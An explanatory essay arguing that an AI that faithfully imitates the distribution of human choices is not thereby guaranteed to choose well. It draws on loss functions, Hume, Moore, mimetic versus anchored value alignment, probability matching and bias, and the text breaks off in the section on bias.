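# Why imitating the distribution of human choices does not certify that a choice is good

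## What it means to copy a distribution of choices

Imitation learning builds an agent, such as a driving system or a chess program, from records of what somebody else did. Designers collect cases in which a person faced a situation and picked an option, then adjust the agent until its picks resemble the recorded ones. In the simplest form, behaviour cloning, the agent learns to predict the demonstrator's next action from the situation. Foster, Block and Misra study this method in general in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* and note that language models also rely on it. In their set-up, the learner receives demonstrations but no reward, and they measure its success by how far it falls short of the demonstrator, without assuming that the demonstrator was any good.

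People rarely all make the same choice, so an agent that imitates a group has to copy how often its members choose each option. If seven diners in ten order the fish and three order the lamb, a good imitator orders the fish seven times in ten. Even if the agent matches the group perfectly in every situation, the match shows only that it chooses as the group does. Judging whether a particular choice is good requires information that the match does not contain.

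*A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2025) describes Centaur, an open language model from Meta that the researchers trained further on 10,681,650 choices made by 60,092 people in 160 psychology experiments. Centaur predicted the choices of people outside its training data better than specialised cognitive models did in all but one of the experiments where the researchers could compare them. It also reproduced the spread of human behaviour. In one learning task, some people repeat whatever choice was rewarded last time, while others plan ahead from the structure of the task. Centaur's simulated runs contained both types and mixtures of the two, much as the human data did. The researchers present these impressive results as findings about prediction.

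### Choice distributions and faithful copies

A choice distribution gives the share of choosers (or of occasions) that goes to each option in a particular situation. Option $a$ has share $p(a)$, and the shares add up to one. Economists call this a stochastic choice function. *Robust Testing Of the Allais Paradox By Paired Choices vs. Paired Valuations* (Echenique and Tserenjigmid, 2026) traces the randomness to two sources. Different people choose differently when facing the same problem, and one person chooses differently on different occasions, either by mistake or because they like variety.

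A 60% share for an option may mean that six people in ten always choose it, or that everyone chooses it six times in ten. The pooled share is the same in both cases, but the difference matters when judging from it whether a choice is good. People who disagree may want different things, while a person who keeps changing their mind about the same problem has more likely made a mistake.

Researchers can't observe $p$ directly, so they count recorded choices. If $n_a$ of $n$ choices were for option $a$, the observed frequency is $n_a/n$, which *A Random Rule Model* (2026) treats as an estimate of an underlying probability in the population. With 100 independent choosers, an estimate of a 10% share has a standard error of three percentage points.

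A faithful copy is an imitator whose probabilities, $q(a)$, equal $p(a)$ for every option in every situation. This is an idealisation, and current language models can miss it by a wide margin when asked to randomise. In *Do Language Models Mix?* (2026), three models told to mix two actions equally gave the action named in the instruction 66.5%, 75.2% and 81.0% of the time. When the instruction set unequal probabilities, one of the models, Gemma 4, gave the more likely action in all 23,040 of its immediate answers. These results are a reason to test for exact copying instead of assuming it, but they are weak evidence about a system like Centaur, because the models were following an instruction and had not been trained on the choices in question.

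Assuming a perfect copy strengthens the case for imitation. If perfectly matching human choices cannot certify a choice, that is, guarantee that it is good, then roughly matching them cannot either.

### Three options

In an invented example, people choose among options A, B and C. Each option has a value, a number that measures how good it is by a stated standard that isn't based on how often people choose it.

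| Option | Value | Share of people who pick it |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 10% |
| B | 0.5 | 60% |
| C | 0 | 30% |

A faithful copy picks A one time in ten, B six times and C three times.

### The loss that training minimises

To push an imitator towards the choice distribution, designers need a penalty that shrinks as the match improves. The usual one is cross-entropy loss, also known as log loss:

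$$H(p,q) = -\sum_a p(a)\,\ln q(a)$$

Each time a person picks option $a$, the model's penalty is $-\ln q(a)$, which is small if the model gave that option a high probability and large if it gave a low one. The loss is the average penalty over everyone's choices. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives the standard objective for a language model's initial training in the same form, with pieces of text in place of options. Binz and colleagues used this loss to train Centaur, counting only the words that recorded a human response.

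For the faithful copy in the example, the loss is

$$0.1(2.303) + 0.6(0.511) + 0.3(1.204) \approx 0.898.$$

No other set of probabilities does better. Han, Hu and Zhang (2026), in *LLM Biases*, give a short proof. Minimise the loss over all $q$ whose entries add up to one, with a multiplier $\lambda$ to enforce that condition. At the minimum, the derivative with respect to each $q(a)$ is zero:

$$-\frac{p(a)}{q(a)} + \lambda = 0, \qquad\text{so}\qquad q(a) = \frac{p(a)}{\lambda}.$$

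Since $p(a)$ and $q(a)$ each sum to 1, $\lambda$ must be 1, and $q(a) = p(a)$. Intuitively, if the model gives one option less than its share, it must give another more, and moving a little probability from the second to the first lowers the loss.

The proof applies to a model that can set its probabilities separately for each situation, which Han and colleagues describe as a best case. They also argue that real training may not reach it. Rare options contribute little to the average loss, so if engineers stop training when it levels off, the model may have learned those options poorly.

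The amount by which a model's loss exceeds the minimum has its own name, the Kullback–Leibler or KL divergence:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_a p(a)\,\ln\frac{p(a)}{q(a)}$$

Cross-entropy equals this divergence plus $-\sum_a p(a)\ln p(a)$, the entropy of the choice distribution. Entropy measures how spread out people's choices are and does not depend on the model, so minimising cross-entropy is the same as minimising the divergence. *Information-Theoretic Foundations for Machine Learning* (2024) states this as a lemma. Chodrow (2017), in *Divergence, Entropy, Information*, proves Gibbs' inequality, that the divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical.

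Chodrow uses a deck of cards to show what KL divergence measures. Suppose you believe that a very large deck holds the four suits in equal parts, but somebody has taken out all the black cards. The divergence between the true deck and your belief is about 0.69. After 100 draws, the probability of a result like the one you see, according to your belief, is roughly $e^{-69}$, or one in $10^{30}$. In imitation, KL divergence measures how quickly an observer could tell the copy's picks from people's, and if it is zero, no number of observations would be enough.

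Here is how four models fare against the people in the example.

| Model's picks of A, B and C | Cross-entropy loss | KL divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q)$ |
|---|---|---|
| 10%, 60%, 30% (faithful copy) | 0.898 | 0 |
| 10%, 30%, 60% | 1.106 | 0.208 |
| 60%, 30%, 10% | 1.464 | 0.566 |
| 100%, 0%, 0% | infinite | infinite |

The model that picks worthless C six times in ten gets a better loss than the model that picks A, the best option, six times in ten. The model that always picks A gets the worst possible loss, because it gives no probability to other options that people choose. This happens because the formula for the loss contains only people's shares and the model's probabilities, not the options' values. Swapping the values of A and C, so that C is the best option and A is worthless, would leave every number in the table unchanged.

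(The order of the two distributions matters. For the model that picks 60%, 30% and 10%, the divergence is 0.566 with people's shares in the first place and 0.757 with the model's probabilities there. For the model that always picks A, it falls from infinity to 2.303.)

Log loss is still an excellent tool for forecasting what people will do. Chodrow describes a game in which a forecaster states probabilities and is then penalized according to what happens. Up to rescaling, log loss is the only penalty that both makes the true probabilities the forecaster's best answer and depends only on the probability given to the event that occurred. It is a mistake, though, to read a low loss as a sign of good choices.

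How low the loss can go depends on how predictable people are. In *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, Oh and Gobet (2026) trained fourteen smaller models on the data used to train Centaur. The eight most directly comparable models, with 0.6 billion to 14 billion parameters, had losses between 0.509 and 0.537 on the experiments they had trained on. Oh and Gobet interpret this narrow range as a possible noise ceiling, the best prediction that the randomness in human responses allows, though they acknowledge that the training method might set the limit instead. On eighteen experiments from outside the training data, the same models had losses between 0.788 and 1.033, so a close match in familiar situations is poor evidence of a match in new ones.

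A perfectly predictable choice can still be worthless. If everybody in the example picked C, a faithful copy would always pick C and reach a loss of exactly zero, even though C is worth nothing.

Researchers who care about quality therefore have to measure it separately. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) train models on records of human chess games and define a reward function that scores each output. Training uses only the loss, and they use the reward afterwards to evaluate the trained model. Finding the average value of a faithful copy likewise requires a separate calculation.

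### What "good" can mean

The values 1, 0.5 and 0 have to come from some standard, and we could use any of several. Suppose a woman is deciding whether to lend her savings to her brother. We could judge her choice by its outcome, based on whether he repays her and whether they both end up better off. We could judge it by her considered aims, meaning what she would want if she knew the relevant facts and had thought it over. Or we could apply a moral principle, such as keeping promises, if she had promised him the money.

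These standards can disagree. The loan may ruin the sister and still be what she owed her brother. Philosophers dispute which standard comes first, but the argument about imitation requires only that a choice's goodness not be determined by how many people make it. Even if most sisters in her position lend the money, we still have to check how the loan turns out, whether it serves her aims and whether it keeps the promise.

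### Three claims about frequency

Talk of agents that "choose as humans do" tends to run three different claims together.

The boldest claim is that being chosen by enough people is all that makes an option good. This is a claim about what goodness is, and anyone who makes it has to explain how what people ought to do follows from what they do.

A much more modest claim is that many people choosing an option is evidence that it is good. If the regulars at a restaurant all avoid the mussels, a stranger has some reason to avoid them too. In symbols, with $G$ for "the option is good" and $F$ for "many people choose it", this means $P(G \mid F) > P(G)$. Whether this holds for a given kind of decision depends on what the choosers know and whether they tend to make the same errors.

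The claim that frequency guarantees that a choice is good, or $P(G \mid F) = 1$, is far stronger than the claim that frequency is evidence that it is good. If true, the stronger claim would certify an imitator's choices. But evidence can fall short of a guarantee, as when a weather forecast is evidence of rain without guaranteeing any. Popular choices can likewise be a useful clue to what is good, and even be sensible most of the time, without being guaranteed to be good.

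One possible counterexample is enough to show that copying the distribution of human choices doesn't guarantee a good choice, and these three options provide one. Only 10% of people choose A, while 60% choose B, which is worth half as much, and 30% choose C, which is worth nothing. Real people might notice that C is worthless, but to rely on that we would need to know that they can tell good options from bad ones, and we can't infer that from the shares. The same shares could come from experts facing a hard problem or from people who misread the question.

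A faithful copy reproduces the whole distribution, including options that few people choose, so four times in ten it picks something other than B, the most popular option. Even someone who held that the most popular option is good simply because it is the most popular could vouch only for the copy's picks of B.

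## Can a choice be good because many people make it?

The strongest claim about frequency is that B is the right choice in the example simply because 60% of people make it. On that view, if 40% of people switched from B to C, C would become the best option, even though nothing about either option had changed except its popularity.

Whether a medicine cures people doesn't depend on how many of them prefer it. The idea that popularity makes a choice good is more tempting in morals and manners. Philosophers have two famous arguments against it. David Hume's is about which conclusions follow from which premises, while G. E. Moore's is about what "good" means. Readers easily confuse the two because many writers now use Moore's phrase "the naturalistic fallacy" for both.

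### Hume's gap between "is" and "ought"

In Book III of the *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), Hume complained that the moral writers he had read would begin with statements about God or human affairs, joined by "is" and "is not", and then suddenly use "ought" in every sentence. He asked for a reason for the change, because "ought" expresses a new relation and he could not see how anyone could deduce it from statements of an entirely different kind.

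The argument from frequency goes directly from "is" to "ought" by concluding that one ought to choose B because most people choose it. The fact that an imitator also chooses B six times in ten doesn't justify this step, since it too describes only what is chosen.

Hume's theory rests morality on human feeling, but not every feeling counts, so the theory doesn't imply that we can settle moral questions by counting feelings. He wrote that if you examine a wilful murder from every side, you will not find its vice until you look into your own breast and find disapproval there. But the feelings that matter are those that arise when we consider a character in general, setting our own interests aside, and we correct them for distance. A diligent servant may stir warmer feelings in us than Marcus Brutus does, yet we don't rate the servant higher, because we know that Brutus would move us far more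 if we stood as close to him.

He also rejected the idea that virtue is whatever is natural, in the sense of common, because heroic virtue is as unusual as the most brutal barbarity. Classifying acts by how often people do them would therefore put heroic and brutal acts in the same class.

### Moore's open question

In *The Subject-Matter of Ethics*, the first chapter of *Principia Ethica* (1903), Moore tests any proposed definition of "good" by asking whether a thing that fits it is good. Suppose "good" means "what we desire to desire". We can still understand somebody who doubts whether what we desire to desire is good. If the definition were correct, that person would be doubting whether what we desire to desire is what we desire to desire, and nobody doubts that. Moore thought that "pleasant", "desired" and "approved" failed the same test.

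"Good" does not mean "what most people choose." Even when we know that most people choose B, we can sensibly ask whether B is good. If the two meant the same thing, we would already have the answer.

The naturalistic fallacy, in Moore's sense, is the mistake of treating goodness as identical with a property of this kind. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moore's Moral Philosophy*, he found it in hedonists such as Jeremy Bentham, in evolutionary ethicists such as Herbert Spencer and even in metaphysical ethicists such as T. H. Green. Hume's gap is a different problem, because a person can infer an "ought" from an "is" without defining anything. A person who defines "good" as "popular" can answer Hume by using the definition to justify the inference, but Moore argues against the definition itself.

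The argument has limits. Moore allowed that everything we desire to desire may be good, so he leaves open the possibility that all popular things happen to be good too. A more serious worry is that an open question shows only a difference in meaning. People could once sensibly wonder whether water was H₂O, even though it was. Philosophers largely dismissed Moore's general view for a time, but it is now enjoying a revival, according to the current version of the encyclopedia's entry.

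Someone could still claim that goodness turned out to be popularity, as water turned out to be H₂O, but they would need the kind of evidence that chemists had. Water's chemical structure explains why it boils and freezes as it does, but a medicine's popularity doesn't explain why it cures people. Nor are people released from their promises because breaking promises is popular.

### Mimetic and anchored alignment

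Kim, Donaldson and Hooker (2018), in *Mimetic vs Anchored Value Alignment in Artificial Intelligence*, apply the argument to machines. In their example, the single premise "Few people tell the truth" is used to conclude that not telling the truth is ethical. They call this the naturalistic fallacy, but they describe the error Hume identified, which is inferring an "ought" from an "is". They claim only that the conclusion doesn't follow from the premise, not that it is false.

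Their rule is that if a conclusion $c$ is normative ($Nc$), and the premises $p$ fully ground it ($Gc$), then at least one premise is normative:

$$(Nc \wedge Gc) \rightarrow Np$$

The word "ground" rules out a logical trick. "Few people tell the truth" validly implies "not everybody tells the truth, or deception is ethical", because adding an alternative with "or" to a true statement can't make it false. The conclusion contains a moral claim, but the premise doesn't support that claim or give anyone a reason to lie.

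Mimetic value alignment, in their terms, makes a machine imitate what people do, prefer or say about values. A machine that faithfully copies human choices is the purest case. Anchored alignment ties the machine's behaviour to things that are valuable in themselves, such as honesty, fairness and health. An anchored machine is honest, apart from well-known exceptions such as lying to a would-be murderer, while a mimetic one is as honest as the average person. Hybrid alignment uses both, with an anchored principle governing how the machine uses observations of people.

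Their best-known case is Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter to learn from the people who talked to it. Users sent it racist and misogynistic messages, Tay began replying in kind, and Microsoft shut it down. This is weak evidence about copying people in general, because the users who wrote to Tay were not a representative sample. It does show how much a machine's behaviour depends on whom it copies. Another of their examples, Amazon's project to identify talented applicants from their résumés, shows the same thing. Amazon abandoned the project after four years, when it realised that the data came mostly from men and had skewed the predictions.

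Johnson and Kuipers built a robotic wheelchair that learned the rules of walking by watching pedestrians. The pedestrians kept to the right, and the wheelchair learned to do the same. Kim and colleagues imagine the same machine learning on a crowded New York pavement, where it would pick up the jostling and become a "demon wheelchair". They class the real one as hybrid, because its designers let it learn among people who behaved well. That seems right, because somebody had to judge which pedestrians were worth copying, and they could not have done so just by counting what pedestrians do.

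The Moral Machine, a website from the MIT Media Lab, asks visitors what a self-driving car should do when it cannot avoid harming somebody. It collected over 30 million responses from more than 180 countries. One research team used the responses to model how people make such decisions, and was careful not to claim more than that. Kim and colleagues do not object to that team's work, but they suggest that "Opinions about a Machine" would be a better name for the website.

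Noothigattu and colleagues treated the respondents as voters. Their method used a Borda count, in which each voter's ranking awards points to the options and the highest total wins. The inference from this result to a verdict is valid if we add the premise that the option with the most points is the right thing to do, but the premise must also be true. Kim and colleagues doubt it, and give the example of Pennsylvania's constitutional convention, which voted 77 to 45 to deny black men the vote. A further problem is that the men who lost the right to vote were not among the 122 people choosing. Any frequency depends on whose choices are counted, and we cannot use the frequency itself to decide who should be included.

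### A test that counts no heads

Kim and colleagues instead offer a generalization test with roots in Kant. Suppose a man steals a watch from an open display because he wants it and can get away with taking it. The theft passes the test only if he could rationally believe that everyone with those reasons might do the same while the reasons still held. It fails because shops would then bring in security, and he could no longer get away with it.

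The same three authors develop the test in a later journal article, Kim, Hooker and Donaldson (2021), in *Taking Principles Seriously*. Write $C(a)$ for the agent's reasons and $A(a)$ for the action. The plan passes only if

$$\Diamond_a\, P\big(\forall x\,(C(x)\Rightarrow_x A(x)) \,\wedge\, C(a) \,\wedge\, A(a)\big)$$

Here $\Rightarrow_x$ means that person $x$ takes the reasons to justify the action, $P$ means "it is physically possible that", and $\Diamond_a$ means "agent $a$ can rationally believe that". The formula concerns what would happen if everyone acted on the plan, and no term in it represents how many people actually do.

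The article adds two requirements. An action must create at least as much expected welfare as any other permissible action, and it must not interfere with other people's ethical plans without their consent. Observing people supplies only the facts needed to apply these principles. For example, an ambulance driver might plan to use the siren on every trip to arrive sooner. The plan fails if observation shows that motorists would ignore sirens that sounded all the time.

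The test's weakness is that it depends on how the agent describes his reasons. A thief could add many more, such as that the shop can absorb the loss, that no employee will suffer, and that he won't feel guilty. Kim and colleagues mention such complications in a footnote and require the agent to state the most general conditions that he takes to justify the act. A clever agent may still find a description narrow enough to pass. Kim and colleagues present the test as a necessary condition for acting ethically and do not try to defend the underlying principles in the article. But one can reject all three principles and still accept the case against mimetic alignment.

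### "Machines ought to have our values"

A supporter of copying can repair the faulty inference by adding the moral premise that machines ought to have our values. The argument can then go from how people behave to how machines ought to behave without deriving an "ought" from an "is" alone.

Kim and colleagues grant this in their 2018 paper but dispute the premise. They point to research showing that most people cheat by a small but significant amount, which would do harm if machines imitated it. They also call the premise self-defeating, because even people don't want to have the values they observe in others, knowing that they will see both good and bad conduct.

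The point about cheating is fair. It relies on the moral judgement that cheating is bad, but no one can argue against a moral premise without making a moral judgement. A defender could answer that we tolerate this much cheating from one another and might tolerate it from a machine. Perhaps we would, but tolerating a choice does not certify that it is good.

"Self-defeating" is too strong. I can refuse to live like my neighbour and, without contradicting myself, want a machine that imitates us both, as an engineer who simulates traffic does. The reply also moves from what people want to what machines ought to do, which is the kind of step the paper warns against. It works better as an objection to those who already think machines should follow people's values. They have to include the value people place on not spreading bad behaviour, which a machine that copied all behaviour would violate.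 But this objection depends on what people want, and it would not apply to a population that was delighted to see its vices copied.

The 2021 article drops the charge of self-defeat and instead asks what facts could justify concluding that machines ought to imitate our behaviour perfectly. The original problem then arises again for this premise. This is a good question to put to someone who thinks the premise is obvious, but it can't refute the premise, because any first principle faces the same question, including the three that the article adopts.

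The real weakness of the mended argument is that it persuades only if the reader shifts between two meanings of "values". Kim and colleagues note that the word can mean what people prefer or defensible ethical principles, but the argument requires it to mean how people behave. If "our values" means our behaviour, the argument is valid, but its premise implies that machines should lie as often as we do, which hardly anyone would accept once it was spelled out. If the phrase means the principles we would stand by, the premise is attractive, but it no longer supports copying what we do.

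The principles cannot come from the data either. A designer who wants to remove the bad examples from a set of human choices needs a standard for recognising them, and the 2021 article argues that using machine learning to generate that standard would be viciously circular. Keeling and a co-author argue in *A Matter of Principle?* that designers owe the people affected by a system a justification for how it operates. The fact that most people would have acted the same way is a weak justification. The paper also argues that the right target for alignment is a set of principles that come out of a fair process.

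### Relativism

Only a crude, majority-based form of relativism would make how often people choose something the standard of whether it is good. The more careful theories that appear to support this standard appeal to something else, usually to norms that people accept or to judgements they would make under better conditions.

Relativists point out that societies disagree about right and wrong, and that nobody has found a neutral way to settle the disagreement. They conclude that there is no standard beyond each society's own code, so the same act can be right by one code and wrong by another, with no further fact about which code is correct. If so, a critic who finds fault with what a society does seems to have no basis for the criticism.

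Moral relativism judges an act by the code a society accepts, which can differ from how its members behave. People can condemn tax evasion and still widely practise it. Under relativism, tax evasion is wrong in that society because it breaks the accepted code, and a machine that evaded tax at the national rate would also be doing wrong. So even if relativism is true, matching the distribution of human choices does not show that a machine's choices are good.

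Even if each person's choice is right by her own standards, as a relativist about individuals holds, imitating the distribution of choices still does not certify that a choice is good. If seven diners in ten order the fish and three order the lamb, all ten may have chosen rightly. But a system that copied this distribution exactly would order lamb for a fish-eater three times in ten.

On the remaining, crude version, an option is exactly as good as it is popular. This awkwardly implies that a reformer is wrong until she wins people over, and that their agreement is what makes her right. Even on this version, always choosing B is better than copying the distribution faithfully. If each option's value equals its share in the running example, always choosing B scores 0.6, while the faithful copy scores $0.1^2 + 0.6^2 + 0.3^2 = 0.46$.

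### Conventions

Driving on the right is a much stronger example of a choice that is good because many people make it. The right is the correct side of the road in France only because French drivers use it, and if they all switched, the left would be correct. Here, what people do seems to determine what one should do, and conventionalists suspect that much of morality and etiquette works the same way.

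Kim and colleagues discuss a subtler example. In some places, pulling out of a side street without waiting for a gap in the traffic is dangerous, and drivers think it wrong. Elsewhere it is acceptable, because drivers on the main road expect it and make room.

The conventionalist is right about these cases, but the cases don't show that frequency is the standard. The standard is that drivers should avoid collisions and respect one another's reasonable expectations. What other drivers do determines which manoeuvre meets that standard, just as ice on the road does. Frequency can't be the standard, because a common practice can also count against an action. For example, the more often ambulances use their sirens unnecessarily, the less useful sirens become.

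Copying the distribution is also a poor way to follow a convention. Suppose that nine in ten drivers keep right, one in ten keeps left, and two oncoming cars pass safely only if both drivers keep to the same side. A driver who always keeps right passes safely 90% of the time. A driver who copies the distribution keeps left one time in ten, and so passes safely only $0.9^2 + 0.1^2$, or 82%, of the time. Even when other people's choices determine which option is best, taking that option every time is better than copying how often people choose it.

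### Cohen's defence of ordinary reasoning

In *Can Human Irrationality Be Experimentally Demonstrated?* (1981, reprinted in 2008), L. Jonathan Cohen defended ordinary human reasoning against psychologists who reported that their student subjects made serious and systematic errors in logic and probability. He found these reports paradoxical, because modern civilisation recruited enough people from among those same students to run its most sophisticated institutions.

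Wason and Johnson-Laird's selection task is one of the experiments in dispute. The experimenter shows a subject four cards, each with its left or right half covered, and asks which covers must come off to find out whether every card with a circle on the left also has a circle on the right. The answer is the card showing a circle on the left and the card showing no circle on the right, since only these could break the rule. Stich (1985) reports in *Could Man Be an Irrational Animal?* that 5 of 128 university students got it right, so a faithful copy of those students would be correct about 4% of the time.

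Cohen argues that such results cannot prove people irrational. In his view, the evidence for a theory of how we ought to reason can ultimately come only from people's intuitions about particular inferences. We build the simplest set of principles that fits most of those intuitions and accept a few exceptions, as physicists do with the gas laws. A psychologist who wants to describe the ability behind people's intuitions starts from the same evidence and idealises it in the same way, so she must arrive at the same principles. The ability people have must therefore match the norm they ought to follow.

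Cohen can still accept that people sometimes reason badly. He borrows from linguistics the distinction between competence and performance. A fluent speaker who is tired or distracted will utter ungrammatical sentences, but we still think she knows her language. Cohen can likewise attribute the 123 students' failures to faulty performance. When researchers posed a problem of the same form about sealed envelopes and the stamps they need, 22 of 24 subjects solved it. This gives him some support, because it suggests that people have the ability but often fail to use it when the problem is about abstract shapes.

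In the passages that Stich quotes, Cohen ascribes to normal people a competence "however often faulted in performance". Because performance may often fall short of this competence, we can't infer it from the number of people who give each answer. *The Rationality Wars*, a forum post, attributes to Cohen the view that the majority's way of reasoning is right by definition, but these passages don't support that reading. If Cohen is correct, the right answer to the card problem is the one that 4% of the students gave.

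The journal *Behavioral and Brain Sciences* printed the article with 29 commentaries, including ones by Kahneman, Tversky, Wason and Stich. Stich later gave his objection at length. French and Korean speakers have different linguistic competences, and he saw no reason to assume that everyone has the same competence in reasoning. That is a question for research, and if people do differ, Cohen's method will yield several theories of correct reasoning with no way to choose among them.

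Stich considers two ways Cohen could repair his view. Cohen could say that each person's competence is right for that person, but then a stupid inference would be acceptable for anyone to whom it comes naturally. Or he could say that the majority's competence is the right one. Stich replies that there may be no majority, and that if there is one, it may be wrong. For example, most people seem to overlook regression to the mean, the tendency of an extreme result to be followed by a more ordinary one. If so, most people reason badly about it, and nobody is inclined to revise statistical theory to match their reasoning.

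Stich's claim that people's competences actually differ was the weaker part of his case. He inferred it largely from studies in which people gave wrong answers, which Cohen's distinction is designed to explain away. The point about regression doesn't depend on that claim. Stich suggests deferring to the competence of experts in the kind of reasoning at issue. This is persuasive for statistics but less so for ethics, because, according to research that Kim and colleagues cite, professional ethicists' judgements about cases are as vulnerable to bias and irrelevant factors as anyone else's. Philosophers still argue about Cohen's starting point. *Rationality and reflective equilibrium* (1994) examines a version, described there as perhaps the most sophisticated, in which people adjust principles and intuitions to each other until they agree. Neither that version nor Stich's deference to experts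 would let us settle what is rational by counting answers.

### Revealed preference

Economists often infer what people want from what they choose. A person gives something up when she makes a purchase but not when she answers a survey, so her purchases may be better evidence of what she wants. This approach also respects her, since it doesn't let an observer overrule her about her own life. If we add the assumption that a person is better off when she gets what she prefers, then whatever she chooses is good for her, and a population's choices are a record of what is good for its members.

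We can't infer a preference from a choice without knowing what the chooser believed. Hume describes a man who sees a fruit at a distance and thinks it will be delicious, though it is disagreeable. He goes after it because he wants something delicious, so his choice isn't evidence that he wants a disagreeable fruit. Choices can also reverse when only the wording of the options changes, and then no single preference fits them.

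Economists can respond by defining preference as whatever a person chooses, even when the choice rests on false beliefs. This definition makes it safe to infer preference from choice, but it removes the reason to think that satisfying preferences makes people better off. The man with the fruit got what he "prefers" in this sense, but it tasted bad. Kim and colleagues more sensibly treat a general preference for some state of affairs as a useful but fallible sign that it does people good.

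Counting choices loses even more information because it doesn't measure how much each choice mattered to the person who made it. For example, if sixty people slightly prefer B and ten badly need A, B is chosen six times as often.

Suppose that whatever a person chooses on a given day is best for her that day. A woman orders fish seven days in ten and lamb on the other three, depending on her appetite. An imitator that has data on how often she orders each dish, but none on her appetite, orders lamb on a random three days in ten. Over a year, it orders each dish about as often as she does, but it orders the wrong one on about 42% of days.

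## How error, bias and inconsistency pass into the copy

The woman who orders fish or lamb always chooses what is best for her, but most records of human choices contain mistakes, and a faithful copy reproduces those too. Some mistakes are noise, which varies between people or occasions, while others are biases, which push many people in the same direction. People's choices can also contradict each other, so they can't all be right even if each looks sensible alone.

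### Noise

Suppose a clerk mistypes one invoice in fifty because she is tired or interrupted. A machine that copies her distribution of choices also mistypes one in fifty, even though it is never tired or interrupted. Combining the work of many clerks could remove most of these errors, but a machine that samples from their choices keeps them.

The same thing happens to robots. Sagheb and Losey (2025), in *Counterfactual Behavior Cloning*, describe a robot arm that learns air hockey from people who sometimes miss the puck. They write each demonstrated action as

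$$a = a^* + \epsilon,$$

where $a^*$ is the action the teacher meant to show and $\epsilon$ is her error. The designers want the robot to learn $a^*$, but their data contain only $a$, so ordinary behaviour cloning copies the misses too.

Sagheb and Losey's remedy is to let the training process replace a demonstrated action with a nearby one, within a distance $\Delta$, when this makes the robot's behaviour simpler and more consistent. In experiments with 20 human teachers, robots learned more effective behaviour this way than with existing methods. But the designers have to choose $\Delta$. Sagheb and Losey advise a small distance for experts and a larger one for beginners, so the designers need to know how skilled the teachers are. The method also works best when all the teachers are trying to show the same thing.

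### Probability matching

Psychologists have long studied a guessing task in which people behave much like a copy that samples. A light turns green 70% of the time and red 30% of the time, at random, and a person wins money for each correct prediction. Her best strategy is to guess green every time, which is correct 70% of the time. Many people instead guess green about 70% of the time and red about 30%, which psychologists call probability matching. Since these guesses have no connection with what the light does next, they are correct only

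$$0.7 \times 0.7 + 0.3 \times 0.3 = 0.58$$

or 58% of the time. Feher da Silva, Victorino and colleagues (2017), in *Exploration and recency as the main proximate causes of probability matching*, give the general formula. If the likelier event has probability $p$, matching is correct with probability $p^2 + (1-p)^2$. Always guessing the likelier event, or maximising, is better by

$$p - p^2 - (1-p)^2 = (1-p)(2p-1),$$

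which is positive whenever $p$ lies between one half and one.

A faithful copy of people who match probabilities is also correct 58% of the time. If its designers made it always guess green, its accuracy would rise to 70%, but its cross-entropy loss would become infinite because people sometimes guess red.

*Probability matching in choice under uncertainty* (Koehler and James, 2009) tested 120 students with a bag of marbles. Forty random draws from the bag had produced 30 green marbles and 10 red ones (or the reverse, for some students). The students then guessed the colours of 20 more and earned 50 cents for each correct guess. If green is the more common colour, guessing green every time earns $7.50 on average, while matching the proportions by guessing green 15 times and red 5 times earns $6.25. Among the 102 students whose data the researchers kept, 46 guessed the more common colour exactly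 as often as they thought it would come up, and only 14 guessed it every time. In a second study, which offered course credit instead of money, 46 students matched their guesses to their expectations exactly and 11 always guessed the more common colour.

The researchers also described both strategies to the students afterwards and asked which would earn more. Of the 46 matchers in the paid study, 18 now ranked maximising higher, while only one of the 14 maximisers switched to matching. A copy trained on those 18 students' guesses would match, even though the students recognised maximising as the better strategy once they heard it described.

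A defender of matching can reply that matching is a side effect of a sensible search for patterns. Someone who finds a pattern in the colours can be right every time, and she will then guess red exactly as often as it appears. There is evidence for this in Feher da Silva and colleagues' review, according to which people who match more closely when the outcomes are random tend to do better when there is a pattern to find. Schulze, Plonsky and Teodorescu (2023), in *Cognitive limitation or sophistication?*, also link matching to pattern search.

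Koehler and James designed their experiment to test this explanation. They told some students only the totals from the first 40 draws and asked how many times they would guess each colour, without letting them order the guesses. These students could neither spot a pattern nor use one, but the researchers found no sign that they matched any less than the other students. It is also unclear why somebody looking for a pattern wouldn't keep guessing green until she found it.

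Feher da Silva and colleagues tried to measure how much searching for patterns reduces performance. They had 84 young adults play a game in which the more likely outcome occurred 70% of the time, and fitted a model of learning to their choices. They estimated that 85% of the players searched for patterns, but that this reduced performance by only 6%. Trying out options to learn more about them reduced it by 19%, and giving too much weight to recent outcomes reduced it by 13%. These figures depend on the model being roughly right. They also come from a game with feedback after every guess, whereas Koehler and James gave none during the paid guesses, so people may match for different reasons in the two tasks.

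A copy fitted only to how often people choose each colour cannot search for a pattern, even if searching is sensible. It guesses red at random three times in ten and does not adjust to the results. An imitator given the whole sequence of outcomes could reproduce the search, and it would then find real patterns about as often as people do.

People don't always match their guesses to the probabilities of the outcomes. Lo, Marlowe and Zhang (2021) found strong evidence of matching in a game with real money (*To maximize or randomize?*). But in the experiments in *Probability matching is not the default decision making strategy*, most people ended up maximising when there were three possible outcomes, though fewer did when there were two. A copy of the players in the three-outcome game would guess well if it were trained on their later choices, but not if it were trained on their early ones.

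### Bias

*On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra et al., 2019) describes a graduate student who starts writing a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and still misses the deadline. Many people underestimate how long their work will take. Because they err in the same direction, averaging their estimates doesn't remove the error.

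Let $t$ be the time a job really takes, $X$ the estimate of a person picked at random, and $\mu$ the average estimate. The average squared error of people's estimates is

$$E[(X-t)^2] = \underbrace{(\mu - t)^2}_{\text{bias squared}} + \underbrace{E[(X-\mu)^2]}_{\text{variance}}.$$

This follows from writing $X - t$ as $(X-\mu) + (\mu - t)$ and squaring it. The result is the two terms above and a cross term, $2(X-\mu)(\mu-t)$, which averages to zero because the estimates above $\mu$ balance the ones below it. The variance measures noise.

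Suppose a job takes 20 days, and people's estimates average 14 days with a standard deviation of 3. The bias is 6 days, so the average squared error is $36 + 9 = 45$. A faithful copy draws its estimates from the same distribution, so its average squared error is also 45.

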